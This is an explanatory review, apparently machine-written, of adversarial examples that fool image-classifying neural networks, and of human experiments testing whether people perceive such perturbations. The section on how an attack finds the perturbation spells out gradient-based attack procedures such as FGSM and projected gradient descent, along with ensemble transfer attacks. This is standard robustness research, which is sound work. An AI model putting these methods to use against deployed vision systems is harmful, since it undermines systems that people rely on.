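# Why adversarial examples fool deep networks but not humans, and what is still unexplained

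## Adversarial examples and what it means to say that people resist them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes, had classified correctly. They then moved each pixel value up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

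A network of this kind takes the numbers that make up an image (one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel), passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and outputs a probability for each class. The weights, often many millions of them, are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them until the network classifies most of a large set of labelled photographs correctly. The usual training set in this field is ImageNet, a public collection of such photographs. A standard network is one trained only on unaltered images.

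Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered the effect and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and on ImageNet the changes were too small for people to see. The altered photographs often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or different training images, which made the effect hard to dismiss as a quirk of one network.

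Adversarial examples were a security problem for engineers and a theoretical one for neuroscientists, because trained networks are among the leading models of how the primate brain recognises objects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) points out that if human perception is stable where the networks are not, the networks are incomplete models of human vision. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) connects the two problems. If the brain resists some class of adversarial examples, a mechanism for resisting them exists and engineers can hope to copy it. If it doesn't, they might do better to design systems that stay secure even when their classifiers make mistakes.

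### Perturbations, norms and budgets

The network receives $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original image, represented as a list of $D$ pixel values, and $\delta$ is the change made to it. The change is an adversarial perturbation if someone chose it by search to alter the classifier's answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as "school bus" for the panda.

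Calling a classification wrong requires a standard of correctness, and the standard is not obvious for a perturbed photograph, which no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people gave the clean image as correct, and assume that the change is too small to alter the true class. Their definition explicitly does not require the change to be invisible. Other definitions do refer to a human observer. For example, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require that the altered input still resemble a valid one to a human. That requirement causes no problems in security work. But if adversarial examples had to leave human perception unchanged by definition, nobody could ever make one for people, and it would be pointless to ask whether people resist them.

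Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation allowed, and it means little without its norm and pixel scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an L-infinity budget of 8 for small colour photographs, on a scale from 0 to 255, and 0.3 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a common scale, the second budget is almost ten times the first. Budgets also have a natural ceiling. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5, on the 0 to 1 scale, can turn any image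 into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

The two norms satisfy $\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{D}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, with equality when every value changes by the full amount. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has $D$ = 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{D}$ is about 388. The table lists the largest L2 norm possible under some common L-infinity budgets, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

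| L-infinity budget | 224 × 224 × 3 (usual for ImageNet) | 256 × 256 × 3 | 32 × 32 × 3 (CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| 32/255 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 7.0 |

An L2 budget only loosely limits how much each value in an image can change. Gaziv and colleagues test people with L2 budgets of up to 30 on images with 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 shifts every value by about 20/255. The same budget would also let an attacker raise 900 values from zero to full brightness, which is all three color values in 300 of the 50,176 pixels, and leave the rest unchanged.

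A perturbation works because its pattern matches the particular image, not because of its size, and finding that match takes a search. Flipping the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image leaves both norms unchanged but removes most of its effect on networks, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

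### How an attack finds the perturbation

The search for an adversarial example uses the same kind of calculation as training. The loss, $L(\theta,x,y)$, is a number that grows as a network with parameters $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss, and adjusts the image to increase it. The rates of change for all the pixel values form the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$.

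Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda's perturbation in a single step. They kept only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moved each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent, the more powerful method that Mądry and colleagues made their standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

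Here $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name. ("Descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) The procedure runs like this:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
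4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of its allowed range.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with 7 rounds during training and 20 for the hardest test. A targeted attack changes the image to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label. If the whole change exceeds an L2 budget, the projection shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$.

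No theorem guarantees that this search finds the most damaging change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but acknowledge that there may be isolated, more damaging changes that such a search would miss.

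That gap affects how to interpret robust accuracy, the main score in the field. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget makes the network's answer wrong. Nobody can try every perturbation, so the published figure is the share that withstood the strongest attacks tried, and the true share is the same or lower. The distinction hardly matters for standard networks. One they tested classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

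### Adversarial training, white-box attacks and transfer

The main remedy is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a single problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of those worst losses. In practice, the computer runs projected gradient descent against the current network, updates the parameters on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats this with new attacks on the next batch. This produces a robustly trained network, which needs to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some ended up giving the same answer to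 every image.

Adding random noise to the training images protects a network much less than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a one-step attack on handwritten digits that could change each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. A network trained with random changes of the same size to every pixel still misclassified 86.2%. A random change to a pixel is as likely to help the network as to hurt it, so the small effects mostly cancel.

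The discussion so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the target network's internals, including its gradients. An attacker without that access can build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Fooling several substitutes at once makes transfer more likely, which is why Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks to make images to show to people.

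### Two comparisons between people and networks

The claim that people resist adversarial examples can refer to the outcome of either of two experiments. In a same-perturbation comparison, the experimenter attacks a network, shows the result to people and checks whether their answers change. In a worst-case comparison, the experimenter searches each system separately for the smallest change that flips its answer to an input $x$, then compares the length of that change, $r(x)$, between a person and a network. So far, a direct search for $r(x)$ has been possible only in networks.

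People's resistance to perturbations made for networks doesn't show that they would resist perturbations made specifically for people. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues illustrates why, with a robustly trained network standing in for the person. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and still got 86.0% right against perturbations made for a standard copy of itself with a budget of 8/255. On that test alone, it would seem almost immune. But its accuracy fell to 64.2% against perturbations made for an independently trained robust copy, and to 50.0% under a white-box attack with the same number of steps. Increasing the steps from seven to twenty lowered it to 45.8%. The network appeared more vulnerable when the substitute resembled it more closely, and how closely any network resembles a person is disputed.

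A positive result doesn't establish how robust people are either. If a perturbation of length 10 made for a network changes a person's answer, then $r$ for that person and image is at most 10, but it could be 9 or 0.1. So people could share some of a network's weaknesses and be far more robust overall, or share none of them and have equally small ones of their own. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this second possibility, noting that even if human adversarial examples are inevitable, people and networks need not have the same ones.

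Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but qualify this with "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". Of these two claims, experiments on people can directly test the second, at least for perturbations made with standard networks.

### Why tests on people give only a lower bound

Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, but an experimenter could in principle estimate one from behaviour by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the answers shift. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a single step would take at least 150,528 trials, even if every answer were exact. Participants in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment completed between 140 and 950 trials each. Some search methods need fewer trials, but they still require long runs of reliable answers about one picture, and people get tired, become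 familiar with the picture and sometimes press the wrong button.

Experimenters have to guess which perturbations might fool people, and they usually use a network to choose them. A perturbation that changes people's answers sets a lower bound on human sensitivity. If none of them do, the result covers only the perturbations tried, so these experiments can't set an upper bound. The lower bound rises when someone finds a better way to choose perturbations, as Gaziv and colleagues did by switching from standard networks to robustly trained ones.

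Noise experiments don't fill the gap. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes with an L2 length of up to 30 leave people's object recognition intact, and describe how the field came to assume that any change of that length would do the same. This assumption is unsafe because the effects of random changes reveal very little about the effect of the worst change, which is also why noise made poor training data. Everyday experience is similarly weak evidence. People do have optical illusions, but as Elsayed and colleagues observe, these don't generally look like small perturbations of natural photographs, and nobody has produced them by the kind of optimisation that finds adversarial examples.

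The history of computer security gives another reason for caution. Wiyatno and colleagues describe several defences that looked strong only because they hid the network's gradients from the attacker. Other researchers got round them, including a batch whose papers a major conference had just accepted. Because the brain's gradients are always hidden, the failure to find weaknesses in people on the scale of a standard network's is weaker evidence that none exist than a decade of failed white-box attacks would be, though it doesn't show that people have such weaknesses.

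### Performance, competence and unequal tests

Even the same-perturbation comparison is hard to run fairly, because people and networks process pictures differently. In people, the signal travels from the retina through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, then through further areas to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate pathway for recognising objects. Neurons early on this pathway respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at one place and angle, while many in IT respond to whole objects or faces across a range of positions and sizes. Convolutional networks, the type used in most of these studies, are organised similarly, applying small local filters first and combining their outputs later, and activity in their deeper layers partly predicts recordings from the primate pathway. A large difference is that visual cortex has many times more feedback connections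 than forward ones, as Elsayed and colleagues note, while all the networks they used passed signals only forward.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so they have the knowledge and poor motor control hides it. Firestone argues that a difference between human and machine answers may likewise come from the conditions of the test. The case for a deep difference is stronger if the difference remains in a fair test, just as chimpanzees still failed to acquire language when they were taught signing instead of speech.

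The most obvious way in which the comparison between people and networks is unequal is the optics of the eye. A network receives every pixel value exactly, whereas a person views a screen through an eye that is sharp only in roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field. The images in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment were 14.2 degrees wide, so most of each picture fell outside that area. To compensate, they put a layer that imitates this blur in front of their networks before attacking them. Some perturbations never reach the eye at all. Firestone points out that the smallest ones don't change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display, and according to Elsayed and colleagues, the panda's perturbation is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store. Failing to see such a perturbation is therefore not evidence about how the brain processes it. The eye's blur is part of the reason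 people at a screen aren't fooled, but anyone asking whether brains and networks compute alike has to remove its effect first.

Viewing time also differs. A one-directional network makes a single pass through its layers, while a person can keep looking, move their eyes and reconsider. Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then covered it with high-contrast patterns. They did this partly to limit feedback in the brain and partly because people make almost no mistakes with longer views, which would make a small effect hard to detect. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for 200 milliseconds and did not cover them with a pattern afterward.

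People and networks also choose from different sets of answers. An ImageNet network chooses among a thousand labels, many of them dog breeds, so a perturbation can cause an "error" by changing the answer from one retriever to another. People in these experiments choose between two options or among nine. Guessing is right half the time with two options and about 11% of the time with nine, so raw percentages from different studies aren't comparable. Both teams merged ImageNet's fine classes into broad ones like "dog" and scored the networks on those.

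People's answers are also noisy. A trained network normally returns the same output each time it receives the same image, whereas a person's answer can vary between trials. Experimenters therefore have to average over many trials or many people to see a small shift. Lapses of attention make the shift smaller still. If someone guesses between two options on a share $\lambda$ of trials, any bias away from 50% shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$. Veerabadran and colleagues call this a minor factor, and their results support this. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, people chose the option that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the perturbation. For lapses alone to explain that gap, participants would have had to guess on about 94% of trials, even though the study screened out people who weren't paying attention.

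## Do perturbations made for ordinary networks affect people?

Perturbations made for standard networks influence people, but so weakly that someone with time to look will usually still identify what the photograph shows. Most of the evidence comes from two behavioural studies, by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 and Veerabadran and colleagues in 2023. All seven researchers who wrote the 2018 paper are among the eleven who wrote the 2023 paper, and Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper is a new analysis of the 2018 data.

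### Large perturbations and very short views

Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation that fools many different networks probably exploits features those networks have in common, and that people might rely on some of the same features. They therefore attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, from six architectures. For each photograph they searched for the altered version $X$ that made this combined probability of the target class as high as possible:

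$$P_{\text{ens}}(y\mid X)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log P_k(y\mid X)\Big)$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $y$. The expression is a geometric mean, so a single low value pulls it down sharply. If nine networks gave the target class a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gave it 0.001, the ordinary average would be 0.81 but the geometric mean only 0.46. An attacker therefore gains little by fooling nine networks and ignoring the tenth. For the main test, the team kept only the pictures that fooled all ten.

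A layer in front of the networks imitated retinal blur, which grew stronger away from the centre of the picture at a rate based on measurements from macaques and on where the viewer would sit. Gradients could pass through this layer, so the search tended to find changes that would survive the blur. The L-infinity budget let each pixel value change by at most 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of that size leaves a visible texture, but a person with unlimited time generally still sees the same object.

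Thirty-eight people took part. They pressed one of two buttons after each brief, masked view of a picture. Each session used one pair of classes, either cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation pushed every cat picture towards "dog" and every dog picture towards "cat", and did the same for the other pairs.

The attacked pictures sharply reduced the accuracy of networks that had not been used to make them. One such network classified 96% to 99% of the clean pictures correctly, depending on the pair of classes, but only 9% to 13% of the attacked ones, according to slides by Elsayed and colleagues. People also did worse on the attacked pictures, though by much less. Their accuracy was lower than on clean pictures in 69 of the 91 combinations of participant and class pair (some participants did sessions with more than one pair).

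### Why a rise in errors proves little

When viewers have only two buttons, anything that makes a picture harder to see produces errors, and every error counts as a choice of the class the attacker wanted. Suppose a perturbation contained nothing dog-like but hid the cat completely on 10% of trials. Viewers would guess on those trials and press "dog" on half of them, adding five percentage points of errors, which is about the size of the effect in this experiment. The extra errors show that the perturbation made the pictures harder to recognize, but not that anyone saw a dog.

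Elsayed and colleagues used two controls to separate these possibilities. In one, they added the same perturbation upside down, which changed the held-out networks' answers on at most 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down in 61 of the 91 combinations. Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The result was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

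Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the upside-down control doesn't rule out an effect from hiding parts of the animal. An upright perturbation lines up with the animal's outline, so it may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one falls elsewhere. The other control rules this out by using pictures that belong to neither class. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation pushed half of these pictures towards each class, with a slightly larger budget of 40. Hiding more of the aeroplane can't favour "dog" over "cat", so any consistent departure from 50% must come from something in the perturbation that relates to the class.

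People chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among quick answers but not slow ones, which Elsayed and colleagues take as a sign that people felt more confident when the perturbation worked. When the correct answer was available, the perturbed pictures tended to slow people down instead, perhaps because the perturbation conflicted with what the picture showed.

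An anonymous reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper objected that cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse, so the attack might cause little of the confusion. The controls mostly answer this, because cats resemble dogs just as much when the perturbation is flipped, and an aeroplane resembles neither. The reviewer's other objection, that people normally look for as long as they like, was harder to answer. In the paper's most striking example, four of six people who glimpsed an attacked spider called it a snake, but none of the 13 who saw it without a time limit did. The team conceded in its 2018 slides that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing.

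Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may become more robust when feedback and sideways connections in the brain have time to act. Alternatively, they suggest, people may remain just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attack on networks without such connections would never find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A later test suggests the effect doesn't disappear completely. Veerabadran and colleagues had 50 people online sort cats from dogs with no time limit, again at a budget of 32. Participants misclassified 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. But this was another two-button task with a correct answer available, and based on the result, the team cautioned that large perturbations may simply hide part of the animal.

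Elsayed and colleagues also hoped that a short view would make the brain work more like a feedforward network, which passes signals only forward. Short views make a small bias easier to detect, but judging by newer evidence, they probably don't have this effect. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people given little time had error rates similar to those of networks, but they failed on different pictures. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) attributes such differences to early processing rather than to slow processes such as feedback from memory.

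### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and the large budget by changing the task. Participants saw two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Experiments 2, 3 and 4 each had about 390 participants, recruited online, and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

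People at home sit at different distances from different screens, so the team searched for perturbations that would still work when the picture was rotated, shifted or shrunk. They attacked six networks together and kept the retinal blur, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, but found no reliable sign that it strengthened the effect on people.

In the table, "cat" and "truck" are example target classes. The shift is the average departure from 50%, in percentage points, towards the picture the networks favoured.

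| Experiment | The two versions shown | Shift (95% confidence interval) | Another possible reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 | One version may simply be sharper |
| 3 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 | The version pushed towards "cat" looks more distorted |
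| 4 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 | The question is odd, and people may interpret it differently |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing of these. Participants judged the same pair of pictures under both questions, in separate blocks of trials, and their choices depended on the question in the direction the networks predicted. Someone who just preferred the sharper or the more distorted picture would have chosen it under both questions. An odd question could make the answers noisier, but it's hard to see how it would produce this pattern.

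Each experiment used four target classes or pairs of classes, and all twelve showed a bias above chance. The bias grew with the perturbation budget but was still present at a budget of 2. Conspicuous perturbations, such as textures in a plain sky, didn't appear to drive it, and in Experiment 4 neither did a few unusual pictures. Participants knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so some might have guessed what a machine would choose, but at a budget of 2 they had very little to base a guess on.

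### What the paired task measures

These percentages are easy to misread as rates at which people were fooled. They measure a preference between two nearly identical pictures, and a standard model of two-choice tasks shows why that is such a sensitive measure. Say that each version gives an impression of "cat-likeness" made up of a part $b$ from the photograph itself, a part $s$ from the perturbation, and random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. The person picks the version with the stronger impression. Since $b$ is the same for both, it cancels:

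$$P(\text{choose version 1})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this model, choosing the predicted picture 52% of the time, as people did in Experiment 4 at a budget of 2, requires a difference between the perturbations of only 0.07 standard deviations. A rate of 56% requires about 0.21.

Attackers have a much harder time when people must name a single picture, because the photograph's own contribution no longer cancels. To make someone call an omelette a cat, the perturbation has to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like an omelette, and it is far too weak to do that. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single attacked pictures, even at a perturbation budget of 16. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer,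 2024) adds that participants in the paired task typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

Networks respond far more strongly than people in the same task. At a budget of 2, the network's rate is 85.3%, which is 35.3 points above chance. That is roughly eighteen times the 2-point effect in people. Networks also change their answer when given one attacked picture on its own.

It is less certain how well networks predict which individual pictures will sway people. Across the 1,536 stimuli in each experiment, the correlation between the human bias and the bias of a separate network was positive but low, from 0.13 to 0.29. Measurement noise is probably part of the reason. With 96 scored trials per person, each stimulus received about 24 answers if the trials were spread evenly, and chance alone would then move its percentage by about 10 points in either direction. That much noise makes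 an average shift of 5 points almost impossible to detect for a single picture, although it is easy to detect over tens of thousands of answers.

### Shape cues and the choice of network

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations made using convolutional networks with those made using self-attention networks. A self-attention network divides the image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. A convolutional network uses local filters, which are closer to the known wiring of the visual system. The team trained both kinds on the same data, to almost the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%).

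In a repeat of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with perturbations from self-attention networks. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. Its 396 participants saw two versions of a photograph, one perturbed by each kind of network, both towards the same class and at a budget of 16. They chose the self-attention version as the better example of the class more often, by 10 to 13 points.

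The team attributes the result to shape. Earlier research had found that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while convolutional networks rely more on texture. In a test of this tendency, the self-attention networks relied on shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional ones 41.7%. The self-attention networks' perturbations also contained more edges, often along contours in the original photograph. Participants tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength accounts for little of the variation between pairs.

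Experiment 5 also lacks the safeguard that makes Experiment 4 persuasive. Both versions were perturbed toward the same class, so there was no opposite question that should have reversed people's preference. People may have favoured whichever version had more visible structure, regardless of the class it was meant to resemble.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images, meaning regularities that involve many pixels at once and go beyond brightness, contrast and simple correlations. The self-attention result partly supports this. If networks so unlike the brain can predict people's choices at least as well as convolutional ones, a shared architecture can't be the main reason for the agreement. But none of the experiments varied the image statistics, so their role in the agreement is still a hypothesis.

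### Brain imaging

A perturbation could change a person's brain activity without changing their behavior. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, looked for this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fourteen people viewed 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects, for 300 milliseconds each. They saw every picture clean, with Gaussian (random) noise, and with perturbations from two attacks that aimed to make the network VGG19 classify every picture as a gibbon.

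Units in a network have no obvious counterparts in the brain, so Han and colleagues compared the two indirectly. For each brain region, they measured how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed, which gave a 48 × 48 table of dissimilarities. They built the same kind of table from the layers of VGG19 and correlated the two. If a brain region and a network both respond similarly to two faces but differently to a face and a chair, their tables will match even if their signals have nothing else in common.

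The brain tables for attacked pictures matched the network's table for clean pictures to a small but significant degree, while those for clean pictures and pictures with random noise did not match it significantly. Behaviour showed no effect. While in the scanner, participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate, and their accuracy was 97.5% for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise differently from other noise, and that some mechanism higher up corrects for it before it affects perception.

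The data are too weak to support that suggestion. Other studies have found that network features predict fMRI responses to ordinary pictures, so the failure to find a match for clean pictures suggests a problem with the measurements. The brain tables for clean pictures even had slightly negative correlations with the tables for altered versions of the same pictures, although one would expect them to be similar. Han and colleagues mention the low signal-to-noise ratio of the recordings. They also matched the random noise to the attacks by eye, so the two may have differed in strength as well as in structure. Finally, the match for attacked pictures extended to the fusiform gyrus, a late stage of object processing, which fits poorly with the idea that a higher area had already removed the effect.

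The behavioural result is also weak evidence that people are immune. Half of the pictures showed faces, and a face that looked like a gibbon would still have been animate, so even a fully successful attack would not have changed the right answer. Everyone also scored close to 100%, which left little room to detect a shift of the size that Veerabadran and colleagues later found. At most, the study provides a hint that brains distinguish adversarial noise from random noise, which they would have to do for the behavioural bias to exist.

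Few brain imaging studies have followed. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) still describes the effect of targeted noise patterns on fMRI responses as unknown. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (2025) bases a defence for networks on the assumption that small perturbations barely change brain activity, but it uses only recordings of people looking at unaltered pictures.

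### Later human tests

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the paired-image experiments. Replication matters here because the effect was only 2 points at the smallest budget, even though the samples were large and the results of several controls were consistent with it.

Much of the newer work with people tests whether they can see a perturbation, which is a different question from whether it changes the category they perceive. A person can notice speckle on a photograph of a cat and still be sure it's a cat. Participants in the paired task showed a bias even though they didn't feel they had grounds for a choice. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether pictures had been perturbed, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. This kind of study can show which budgets are visible, but not whether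 anyone sees a hint of another object.

*SCOOTER* (2025) bears more directly on the reasoning behind the 2018 experiment, in which Elsayed and colleagues had hoped that perturbations that transfer widely between networks would also affect people. It collects human ratings of how noticeable various attacks are, using attacks with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, and compares the ratings with how many of four other networks each picture fooled. It concludes that success across networks can't substitute for human perception. The ratings don't refute the 2018 reasoning, since they measure how noticeable the changes are and not which category people see, but they suggest that fooling a few more networks is a poor guide to what people will see.

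Results on naming are less uniform. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the study by Gaziv and colleagues, comes from a separate team. Its abstract describes human category reports as "highly stable" under small perturbations from standard networks. By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which is mainly about adversarial training, reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures often make people give the wrong label. Those pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they contain much less detail about the original object to outweigh the perturbation.

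### Influence without misnaming

The claim that perturbations made for networks don't fool people holds up well if "fool" means making someone misname an ordinary-sized photograph that they can look at for as long as they want, with perturbations of the sizes common in machine learning. The claim is probably false if it means that the perturbations affect people no more than random noise does. In both the two-wrong-answers condition and Experiment 4, people were biased towards the class the attacker had chosen, and neither blur nor distraction explains that.

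Veerabadran and colleagues describe an attacked picture as containing a predominant signal, the photographed object, and a subordinate one, the perturbation. People and networks seem to respond to both, but the object nearly always has the stronger influence on people, while the perturbation has the stronger influence on a standard network. A theory of adversarial examples would have difficulty explaining the paired-image results if it assumed that the perturbation means nothing to people, or the gap between 52% and 85.3% if it assumed that people and networks use the same features in the same way.

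The effect on people may also be small mainly because standard networks are poor at finding the changes people are sensitive to, rather than because people are insensitive to perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues' results with robustly trained networks suggest this.

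## Searching for small changes that do fool people and monkey neurons

To find perturbations that affect people more strongly, researchers have tried other stand-ins for the visual system, most often a robustly trained network. They attack the stand-in, then show the resulting images to people or monkeys. Some teams first adjust the network to predict recordings from one animal's neurons.

Gaziv and colleagues had three reasons to expect robustly trained networks to work better than standard ones for finding small changes that fool people. Perturbations made for robustly trained networks often look meaningful to people, unlike those made for standard networks. The internal activity of robustly trained networks also matches recordings from the primate visual pathway more closely. And in earlier work, neurons in monkey IT were about as sensitive to small changes as the deep units of these networks.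 Modest perturbations still change a robustly trained network's answers, so if people resemble the network, modest perturbations should change their answers too.

### Changing what people report

The team used a standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and three versions trained against L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 and 10, respectively. They recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed places on every trial. The team used a few trials with a plain circle or triangle to measure how often each person answered at random, and corrected the scores for this.

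In the first experiment, the perturbation only had to drive the network away from the right answer. The network trained at a budget of 3 produced the most effective perturbations. At an L2 budget of 30, they left about 90% of people's answers no longer naming the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect. Random noise of up to that size also had little effect. People made errors on 13.4% of pictures with noise and 11.6% of clean pictures, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

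As in the two-button tasks, errors alone don't show that people saw a different animal. Random answers would be wrong eight times out of nine, or 89%, so a perturbation that only made the dog unrecognizable could produce the same error rate.

To deal with this problem, the perturbation in the second experiment had to push the picture towards one particular class out of the other eight. At a budget of 30, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. For comparison, the team blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target class until the change reached the same length. Two natural photographs are typically about 132 apart, so a blend at a budget of 30 contains a little under a quarter of the second picture. People chose the target class no more often for these blends than for unaltered pictures.

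Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted test with other pictures, still at a budget of 30. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% for assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise, although the noise pictures were often unconvincing for some classes. The method also worked for nine more animals, such as koalas and octopuses, though somewhat less well on average. To target each one, the team averaged the network's internal features over 60 photographs of that animal and pushed the picture towards the average. They also aimed at two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and the answers were often split between the two.

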